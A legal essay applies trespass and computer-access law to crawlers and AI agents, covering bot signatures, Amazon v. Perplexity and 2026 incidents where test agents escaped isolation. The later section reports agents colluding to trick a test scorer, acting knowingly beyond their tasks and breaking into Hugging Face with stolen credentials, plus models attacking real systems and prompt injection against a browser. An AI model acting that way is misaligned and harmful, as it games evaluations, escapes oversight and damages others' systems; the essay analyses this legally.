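In X Corp. v. Bright Data, Bright Data argued that X Corp. had implicitly consented to its visits because it had viewed public pages as anyone could. In its November 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acknowledged that alleging an unauthorised visit to a public site "is no formality", because the internet exists to exchange information. But Judge Alsup rejected the comparison with ordinary users, who do not make millions of requests from rotating addresses. He also rejected a comparison with Google. X Corp. let Google crawl certain posts,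 but it had allegedly withdrawn any permission from Bright Data through both its terms and its technical limits, and Bright Data knew this and kept accessing the site.

At least on X Corp.'s allegations, an owner may admit one crawler and refuse another. Alsup did not decide whether the terms or the limits alone would have been enough, and he did not rely on robots.txt.

### Signing a request

An owner who wants to admit one bot and refuse another has to tell them apart. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and several companies may share a cloud provider's IP addresses. Web Bot Auth is a proposed method for bots to identify themselves with cryptographic signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol. Suppose a company runs a shopping agent that visits shop.example:

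1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls, such as agent.example.
2. Before each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text. This includes the name of the shop's site, the address of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours later. The agent sends the signature with the request.
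3. The shop's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks that it matches the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced a match.
4. The shop decides what to do. It can serve the page, limit the agent's requests, ask for payment or refuse.

A valid signature shows only that someone holding the key signed the message, not who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If the signature covers only the site's name, someone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on the site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend signing the page's path as well. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the method a "passport for agents", but a government checks a person's identity before issuing a passport. An agent's operator creates its own key and can start again with a new one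 at a new address.

For a trespass claim, signatures would mainly help to prove notice. If a server refuses a signed request, the agent's operator can hardly deny that the request was its own. Signatures would not settle whether a customer's permission is enough to authorize access, because the protocol does not identify the person an agent works for.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group had adopted the protocol as a draft by September 2026, but it was not yet a standard. The IETF's agenda for a July meeting also included a proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection firms have already begun to implement the method, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a Cloudflare programme that recognises signed agents.

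### Charging for entry

A site can also make its consent conditional on payment. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns the error code 402, "Payment Required", with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it pays. Cloudflare announced such a service in July 2025. *terms.txt* proposes a protocol that covers both consent and compensation.

A posted price helps prove refusal, because an operator who sees it and takes the page some other way knows that access was not free. But it is poor evidence of harm: in *Thrifty-Tel*, the court overturned a damages award that the company had calculated from its own price list.

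Publishers may also earn very little by charging per fetch. Suppose a news site charges one cent, and 500 people ask ChatGPT about the same article within half an hour. Since OpenAI reuses a stored copy for about that long, the site could earn one cent for 500 answers. Chen and colleagues point out that the publisher can't tell how many answers ChatGPT has drawn from a single fetch. Websites can specify how long others may keep a copy, but not how many people it may serve, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored the time limits.

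### Agents that do not sign

Signing and paying work only if bots identify themselves. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators, and they warn against inferring anything from a missing signature, because most requests have none. An unsigned agent that labels itself as a browser can therefore pass as a person. xAI's fetcher uses such labels, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests, only 38 came from hosting providers, so blocking data centres would have missed most of the other 62. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centred on Perplexity's refusal to label its shopping agent.

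*FP-Agent* notes that browsing agents can use their language models to solve CAPTCHAs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which challenges did not reliably stop agents, although other researchers could distinguish agents from people by their behaviour.

Signing can even put an agent at a disadvantage. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a large network now blocks agents by default from pages that carry advertisements on new domains. An agent that identifies itself there may be easier to block than one posing as a browser. The owner could refuse every unsigned visitor, but that would shut out human readers, whose browsers do not sign. Operators will have more reason to sign if sites offer signed agents benefits such as higher rate limits. A court might also treat a false label as evidence that the operator knew the agent was unwelcome, but the owner would first have to detect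 the agent and, in California, still prove harm.

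## Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters the server when an agent acts for a user

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its shopping agent, which neither signed nor labelled its requests. Perplexity had its users' permission, but Amazon had clearly refused it access. Power Ventures was in the same position after Facebook's letter. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, concluding that the customer, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

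### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and uses the same underlying code as Google Chrome. An optional feature called the Assistant can carry out tasks in it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' description of the process. Suppose a customer who has signed in to Amazon asks for a toaster under $100:

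1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the browser and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as to open a particular listing.
3. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction and sends the resulting request to Amazon.
4. Amazon returns the next page to the customer's computer, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

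The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon throughout. Perplexity still learns a good deal about the account, since a screenshot can show past orders or a delivery address. Amazon could not easily tell Comet from Chrome because Comet sent Chrome's user-agent string.

Perplexity had earlier tried a different design. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that from November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. In that arrangement, Perplexity was the account holder and the customer was not signed in to Amazon.

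### Amazon's objections

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. Comet launched in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, and Amazon says it detected Comet's assistant in August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises the complaint's account of what followed. A Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic". On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Perplexity made the browser free to everyone on October 2. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31 and sued on November 4.

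Amazon had also suspended customers' accounts but later reversed the suspensions, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

Amazon's complaint used the language of property, describing a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). But Amazon relied on the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), rather than on trespass to chattels.

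Amazon gave several reasons for wanting to exclude the Assistant. In a public statement quoted by Payments Dive, it said that outside shopping applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It also raised concerns about the security of customers' accounts, citing published weaknesses in Comet. In October 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, had disclosed ways to plant instructions in a web page that the Assistant would follow as if the user had given them. In its letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would spoil a shopping experience Amazon had spent billions of dollars developing.

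Perplexity thought Amazon was protecting its advertising. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Perplexity's remark that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" and reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT.

Both explanations are probably partly true. A browser that obeys instructions hidden in a page is dangerous inside an account with a saved credit card, and a shopper who never sees a sponsored listing is worth less to Amazon. An owner with a right to exclude doesn't normally have to justify using it. The reasons matter more when the owner must prove harm, or when a judge must weigh the public interest before granting an injunction.

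### The injunction of March 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) sets out her reasoning. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She held that under *Power Ventures*, a user's consent is not enough once the site has expressly withdrawn permission.

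Amazon met the $5,000 loss requirement with the hours its staff had spent building tools to block and detect Comet. Chesney acknowledged that the Supreme Court's comments on "technological harms" in *Van Buren* complicated this, but she still counted the hours. She found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it. That reasoning comes close to treating an unwanted visit as irreparable harm in itself, as Judge Whyte did when he compared eBay's right to exclude with a patent holder's.

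Perplexity warned that it would lose its lead in AI shopping and its investment in Comet. Chesney replied that Comet could still go everywhere on the web except Amazon's password-protected accounts. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of those accounts and to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. She also refused its request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond.

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, criticised Chesney's order for ignoring the new questions in the case, namely whether an AI agent resembles a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password, and whether users have their own interest in delegating ordinary tasks. He also thought *Power Ventures* was a poor match, because Power was building and promoting a competing service, whereas Comet's user is simply shopping. He accepted that platforms have real interests in preventing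 fraud and in knowing when a program is using an account.

His point about delegation is strong as policy, but Chesney was bound by *Power Ventures*, which makes the site's refusal decisive. She could have departed from it only by finding a relevant difference, and the appeal judges later found one that the court in that case had hardly discussed.

### The arguments on appeal

Chesney had delayed her order for seven days. On March 17, before it took effect, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended it for the length of the appeal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users". PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned in its opening brief that platforms could otherwise use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

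Amazon had already answered the argument about access in the trial court. MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025) summarises Amazon's position that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the requests pass through the customer's computer.

The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in a friend-of-the-court brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Firefox maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. EFF's main point, which it repeated after the ruling, was that users operate the tool. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research. Journalists and researchers also use automated tools to collect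 information from platforms that would prefer they did not.

The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, supported Amazon. Its members have a stake because an agent with a subscriber's login could read paywalled articles and pass them on. That concern is partly about copying, for which publishers have copyright claims that Amazon, whose dispute was about shopping, did not have.

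*9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that at the June 11 hearing, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law passed long before modern AI.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) gives a full account of Judge Milan Smith's opinion. He began with the word "access", which *Van Buren* had defined as entering a computer system or a part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person. However advanced the Assistant is, he wrote, it is "a tool, not a person", so the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but doing so was not in itself entry.

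Smith read *Power Ventures* as a decision about authorisation in which the judges had assumed, with little analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. He also discussed a 2022 ruling on BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The trial judge had found that the extension did not communicate with Meta's servers. Smith conceded that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with Amazon's.

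He also relied on the rule that judges read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was entering Amazon's servers illegally, its users were helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people for shopping with an AI browser.

The state claim failed for the same reason. California's act covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed, and it defines access broadly enough to include causing data processing. Smith still focused on the person who makes or causes the access, whom he identified as the user.

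The decision rests on the finding that the customer's computer sent every request. Calling the Assistant a tool does not by itself settle whether Perplexity, the company Amazon sued, accessed Amazon's servers. A crawler is also a tool, and its operator clearly accesses the sites it visits.

Whether that should be enough depends on whether Perplexity's instructions to the browser are more like spoken directions or remote control. If a driver follows a friend's directions into a private car park, only the driver enters. If the friend steers the car by remote control, it is much harder to say that the friend played no part in the entry. Comet has features of both. The customer chooses the shop and the task, but Perplexity's system chooses each click, and the browser carries it out. Smith treated Perplexity's instructions as directions, while Amazon treated them as remote control.

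His reasoning looks weakest on the state claim, because an instruction that makes a browser open a page seems a natural example of causing access. The customer also causes it, but the statute doesn't appear to limit causation to one person. On the federal claim, IAPP cites *Ryanair v. Booking*, a dispute over flight data, for the view that a company can be liable under the CFAA for directing or inducing someone else's access. That theory would still require the customer's own access to be unauthorised, which again raises Smith's worry about criminalising customers.

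### Harm, the public interest and the limits of the ruling

Smith also rejected Chesney's other grounds for the injunction. He found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. He considered worse shopping through the Assistant an abstract injury, and reasoned that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it, not Amazon, for a bad choice. He found the evidence on security limited. He also concluded that the injunction would harm the public because it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to the opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

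The point about blame is persuasive when a customer gets the wrong toaster, but less so when an account is hijacked, since a customer whose card is misused on Amazon will probably call Amazon. Smith said that Amazon had offered little evidence of this risk, but he did not rule out that it could justify an injunction.

Smith kept the decision narrow, stating that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The holding covers the meaning of "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant on the evidence then before the court. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, "including tort claims". He added in a footnote that the outcome did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

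On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### Ticketmaster v. RMG

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, commented on the second post and compared the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute he associates with Hannah Montana concert tickets. RMG, as he understands the murky facts, gave ticket brokers software that they used to buy scarce tickets before ordinary fans could. RMG also relayed purchase requests through many of its IP addresses, which made them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

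Goldman asked whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or that Amazon should win against Perplexity on some other theory. He suggested that the cases may be consistent if a software provider becomes the responsible party once it helps its users enough, though nobody yet knows how much is enough, and finding out will be expensive for defendants.

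On his account of the facts, RMG is easier to hold responsible because the requests passed through its own network. Perplexity's system, however, looks at each page and decides what to do next, which RMG's may not have done. If the test is whose equipment contacts the site, RMG entered the server and Perplexity didn't, but Perplexity's position is weaker if the test is who decides what the software does there.

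Goldman also cited *Cablevision*, in which a court held that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the recordings were on the company's equipment. The court focused on who had chosen to make a particular copy and did not treat the machine's location as decisive. A customer who asks the Assistant for a good toaster has chosen less than a viewer who records a particular programme, because the Assistant makes the remaining choices.

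### Back in the trial court

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the judges something "its own servers contradicted". Smith's ruling depended on which computers contact Amazon, so evidence that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly could revive the CFAA claim. But the amended complaint relies on contract law, which lets Amazon take up the invitation in Smith's footnote without showing who accessed its computers.

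Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on September 20, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who used Muse to shop saw a popup notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it cannot see passwords or payment methods, because the agent uses them from secure storage.

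The popup is the kind of self-help that the law of chattels has always allowed. It is also legally useful because it tells each customer that Amazon objects, which a long page of terms may not do.

### Who touches the servers

Nobody has yet tested these facts against trespass to chattels, whose test differs slightly from the CFAA's. Intermeddling includes intentionally causing contact with the thing, even indirectly, as when someone sets a dog on a neighbour's sheep. An instruction from Perplexity's servers to open a listing leads almost immediately to a request at Amazon's server, without any further decision by anyone. Perplexity therefore has a harder time denying contact under that definition than it had denying access under the CFAA.

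Two parts of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning also do not apply to the tort. The tort has no provision limited to "whoever" accesses a computer, although its defendants must be people or companies, and the rule about ambiguous criminal laws does not apply to a civil claim.

Perplexity would reply that the maker of an ordinary browser also brings about contact with every site its users visit, yet nobody thinks it intermeddles with all of them. But the browser's maker doesn't know or choose where a user goes, whereas Perplexity's system reads an Amazon page and selects the next one during the visit. A court could reasonably treat a company that takes part in directing the contact differently from one that only supplies the means.

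The table compares Comet with designs in which the provider's machines contact the shop. It assumes that the shop has refused in writing and that California law applies.

| How the agent shops | Who sends requests to the shop | CFAA claim against the provider | Trespass claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the customer's own browser | The customer's computer | Unlikely to succeed | Contact arguable, harm required |
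| Provider's server signs in as the customer | The provider's computer | Stronger, under *Power Ventures* | Contact clear, harm required |
| Provider uses accounts it manages itself | The provider's computer | Stronger still, since no customer's login is involved | Contact clear, harm required |

Ropes & Gray advises developers that "architecture matters" for this reason. The distinction gives companies a reason to run agents on their customers' machines, where sites have the most trouble telling the agent from the customer. The ruling therefore discourages agents from identifying themselves, even if sites want them to.

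### Whether Amazon's refusal binds its customers

If Perplexity is the one that contacted Amazon's servers, it seems to have done so without consent, because Amazon had refused it by name. A customer's permission doesn't change this, because customers don't possess the servers and so can't grant others access to them. A tenant can invite a friend whom the landlord dislikes because the tenant possesses the flat. An Amazon account is more like a gym membership, which doesn't let a member admit someone the gym has banned.

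Perplexity would answer that it never entered Amazon's servers, and that it is closer to a coach who phones a gym member from home to say which machine to use next. The gym may forbid phones, but its complaint is then against the member who breaks the rule.

Amazon could make that complaint. An owner can consent to some uses of a thing and not others, as eBay did. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on its public pages. A customer who sends an undisclosed agent into an account therefore exceeds what Amazon permits. If the customer's contact with the server is wrongful, Perplexity could be liable for helping to cause it, even if only the customer made it.

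Much depends on whether the customer knew that Amazon did not allow the agent. Many shoppers have never read the Conditions of Use, and under the Restatement they can rely on what Amazon reasonably appears to allow. A customer who continues after seeing the Muse popup can't rely on that appearance.

Goldman asked how the ruling affects users and whether Amazon might now bring computer-crime claims against them. Such claims look weak under *Van Buren* because customers are entitled to access their own accounts, and Amazon objects to how they use that access. Contract and trespass claims would not face that obstacle, but the reversed suspensions suggest that suing customers would be bad for business. Amazon's practical options are to block the agent, sue its maker, or close accounts one at a time.

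McCarthy and others would prefer customers to have the last word. A piece in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that courts should presume user-directed agents to be authorised. That presumption fits the CFAA better than trespass, since the statute is aimed at break-ins and a customer's use of their own login isn't one. In property law, it would give customers a power over Amazon's machines that nobody else has over someone else's chattel. A court might still reach a similar result by reading an account holder's permission broadly enough to include ordinary help with shopping unless Amazon clearly says otherwise, which it now has.

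### The harm Amazon would have to prove

In California, Amazon's trespass claim would still have to meet *Hamidi*, and most of the harms Amazon alleges would not count. Judge Chesney accepted the hours Amazon's staff spent keeping the Assistant out as loss under the CFAA, but *Hamidi* does not treat that time as harm. If a shopper ends up with a worse toaster or Amazon loses advertising, the servers still work as designed. Those harms affect Amazon's service rather than its servers, and WhatsApp's trespass claim failed on that distinction.

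A security breach might cause a different kind of harm. If an agent obeyed a malicious instruction and corrupted account data, Amazon could cite the impairment of its system. The published weaknesses in Comet make this possible, but they are not evidence that it has happened or is likely to happen on Amazon's servers, so they may not meet the requirement of threatened injury for an injunction.

The remaining issue is server load. Comet is a full browser, so each page it opens costs Amazon about as much to serve as a page opened by a person, but an agent may open more pages. Suppose a person looks at 10 pages before buying a toaster and an agent looks at 40. If agents handle one shopping trip in a hundred, Amazon serves 3 percent more pages. If they handle half, it serves 150 percent more. Amazon could probably absorb the smaller increase. The larger one would require new servers, and on Judge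 Alsup's reasoning in *X Corp.*, the money spent on them could measure a real loss of use.

Even then, Amazon would be complaining about visits that often end in a sale. A defendant would say that only the extra 30 should count, since the shopper would otherwise have loaded pages in person. The defendant would also say that Amazon chose to sell to people who use agents when it took their money. Amazon answers that it made no such choice, because the agents concealed themselves. Amazon would also have to separate Perplexity's share of the extra traffic from that of Muse and every other agent.

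Amazon might do better in New York or North Carolina, where some courts have not required proof of harm. There the case would depend on whether Perplexity caused the contact and whether Amazon's refusal limited its customers' permission. Amazon has good arguments on both points, but a judge persuaded by the Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one shopping would probably be reluctant to enjoin Perplexity.

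## The 2026 break-ins: agents that entered private systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had invited them, whereas Perplexity could point to a customer who had invited its Assistant into an Amazon account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it had meant to isolate. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

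### What the agents did

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

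On July 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent tries to exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw offered no way in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. They organised joint projects to trick the program that scored the tests. One project grew into the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

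*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems. They reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had gone out to users.

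Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9, and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During cybersecurity tests, its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behaviour, but judged it misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

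### Who has sued

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29, and California sued the company on November 16. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes LASST's claims, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state's.

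| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-access law (CDAFA) | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main allegation | OpenAI caused the access knowingly or in wilful blindness | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards |
| Remedies sought | An injunction | An injunction, repayment of losses and profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

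California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another statute. LASST needs this because only owners and lessees of computers or data can sue under the CDAFA. A private plaintiff must still have lost its own money or property, and LASST relies on the work and resources it diverted to respond to the incident. In a 2023 case about a doctors' association, the Supreme Court of California accepted diverted staff time as such a loss, although it had earlier refused to count Intel's staff time as harm to Intel's computers.

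OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI responded to California's suit by arguing that "every major AI lab" faces the same problem, The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would be about $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting misled customers could greatly increase the total, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

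Neither suit includes a trespass claim, and no owner of a breached system appears to have brought one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' activity and to commit $100 million of computing power for work on cybersecurity tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

### The tort applied to a locked server

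If Hugging Face sued in trespass, it could easily show that it had not consented. It invites the public to download files from its website but not to enter its internal databases, and a stolen credential is good evidence that its user lacked permission. The agents' commands reached the machines and made them act, which is enough contact under *Thrifty-Tel* and *CompuServe*. Possession might be a problem if the machines belonged to a cloud provider, because Century 21 lost its Canadian trespass claim over possession.

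Harm is harder to establish. Dispossession would be the most useful theory because it requires no further damage. Section 221 of the second Restatement of Torts covers barring an owner from a thing as well as taking it away. An agent that changed the administrators' passwords and locked them out would clearly qualify. Dubach notes that the agents at Hugging Face obtained write permissions, so they could have altered some of what they reached. But there is no public sign that staff lost control of any machine. A judge could extend dispossession to an intruder who shares control, because the owner no longer decides alone what the machine does. The extension would sensibly exclude a crawler that only receives pages, since it controls nothing.

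Hugging Face could also argue that a server is worth less while someone may have tampered with it. The Restatement's toothbrush example supports this better than it supports Atkinson's theory about lost readers, because here the contact itself causes the loss. However, Judge Hamilton refused to count the money WhatsApp spent responding to NSO's attack. NSO used WhatsApp's servers as designed, whereas agents with write permissions could have left something behind. If Hugging Face had to take a server offline to inspect and rebuild it, the intrusion caused that loss of use, but the cost of stronger defences against the next intruder still would not count.

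If an agent had instead used a stolen password, read one dataset and left, *Hamidi* would rule out a trespass claim in California. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Reading a medical record may harm the patient, but it leaves the machine unchanged. California's version of the tort therefore gives more protection to a public website that crawlers have slowed than to a password-protected database that an intruder reads without disrupting it.

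The computer-access statutes fill part of this gap, and other laws may apply. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of states argued that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Hugging Face is based in New York, and if a judge applied that state's law, the company might not have to prove harm, under *Register.com*.

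The harm rule also assumes that owners can protect themselves against harmless meddling, and agents weaken that assumption. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, but the agents still found a route in. Hugging Face said that such agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". Filters that stop nearly every attempt may be adequate against a person who gives up after fifty tries, but much less so against hundreds of agents that share what they learn.

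### Whose intent counts

A crawler's operator intends the crawler's contact with servers, even without choosing each server. Under the Restatement, knowing that contact is substantially certain to result also counts as intent, and the person need not know that the contact is wrongful.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, and nobody there sent them to Hugging Face. It is also hard to identify one agent that made the decision to go there. METR found that a single agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and that other agents passed work on in turn.

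An owner could try to prove that OpenAI was substantially certain a break-in would occur. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that agents used an internal system to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

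These facts would make another escape foreseeable, but substantial certainty requires more. The commentary to the third Restatement of Torts gives the example of a landowner who commissions a tall building and can confidently predict that some workers will be hurt. The landowner does not intend those injuries, because he knows only that a large project will injure someone, not that it will injure a particular person. Similarly, OpenAI may have had reason to expect that one of its agents would eventually enter somebody's system, without knowing that it would be Hugging Face's.

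Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The owner must still prove intent in trespass, however. LASST's CDAFA claim has a similar difficulty, because that law requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. LASST's answer is "wilful blindness", which would need evidence that people at OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out what the agents were doing.

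### Mistaken belief in consent

In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions were wrong about whose machines they were attacking. Courts are strict with people who make the same kind of mistake. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), an Illinois court held hunters liable for the value of a dog they had shot, though they believed in good faith that it was a wolf. They were liable because they had meant to shoot that animal, even though they were wrong about what it was.

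Section 244 of the second Restatement applies this principle to consent. A mistaken belief that the owner has agreed is no defence unless the owner caused the mistake. Suppose a company hires a security tester to break into a practice network but accidentally gives the tester a stranger's address. The tester intends to enter that server and would be liable for any harm to it, because the stranger did nothing to suggest that the server was part of an exercise. The tester might recover any damages from the company, but that would not affect the stranger's claim.

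If a court treated Claude's choice of target as Anthropic's own, section 244 would make the configuration mistake irrelevant. If only the engineers' intentions count, the answer is less clear. They meant the models to attack whatever machines the test contained, and a server's owner could argue that they made the same mistake as the hunters. Anthropic could reply that the hunters saw and aimed at a particular animal, whereas its engineers never selected a real server. This reply seems stronger where a model searched for targets than where the test setup directed it to the wrong machine.

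OpenAI could not use the same argument about mistake, since its agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. If that reasoning counted as the company's, intent would be the easiest element to prove.

### Negligence or employer-style liability

The third Restatement of Agency (2006) describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other instrument. The Ninth Circuit similarly described Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. People who deliberately use a tool on someone's property are responsible for the contact. But if a car's brakes fail and it rolls into another car, the driver has not committed an intentional trespass, and the other car's owner must usually sue for negligence.

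Negligence means causing damage by failing to take reasonable care. It fits California's description of the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and the view of some security researchers, reported by TechSpot, that human error in setting up the test environment was to blame. OpenAI's remark that all the major labs have this problem would be a weak defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. For that reason, a federal appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none.

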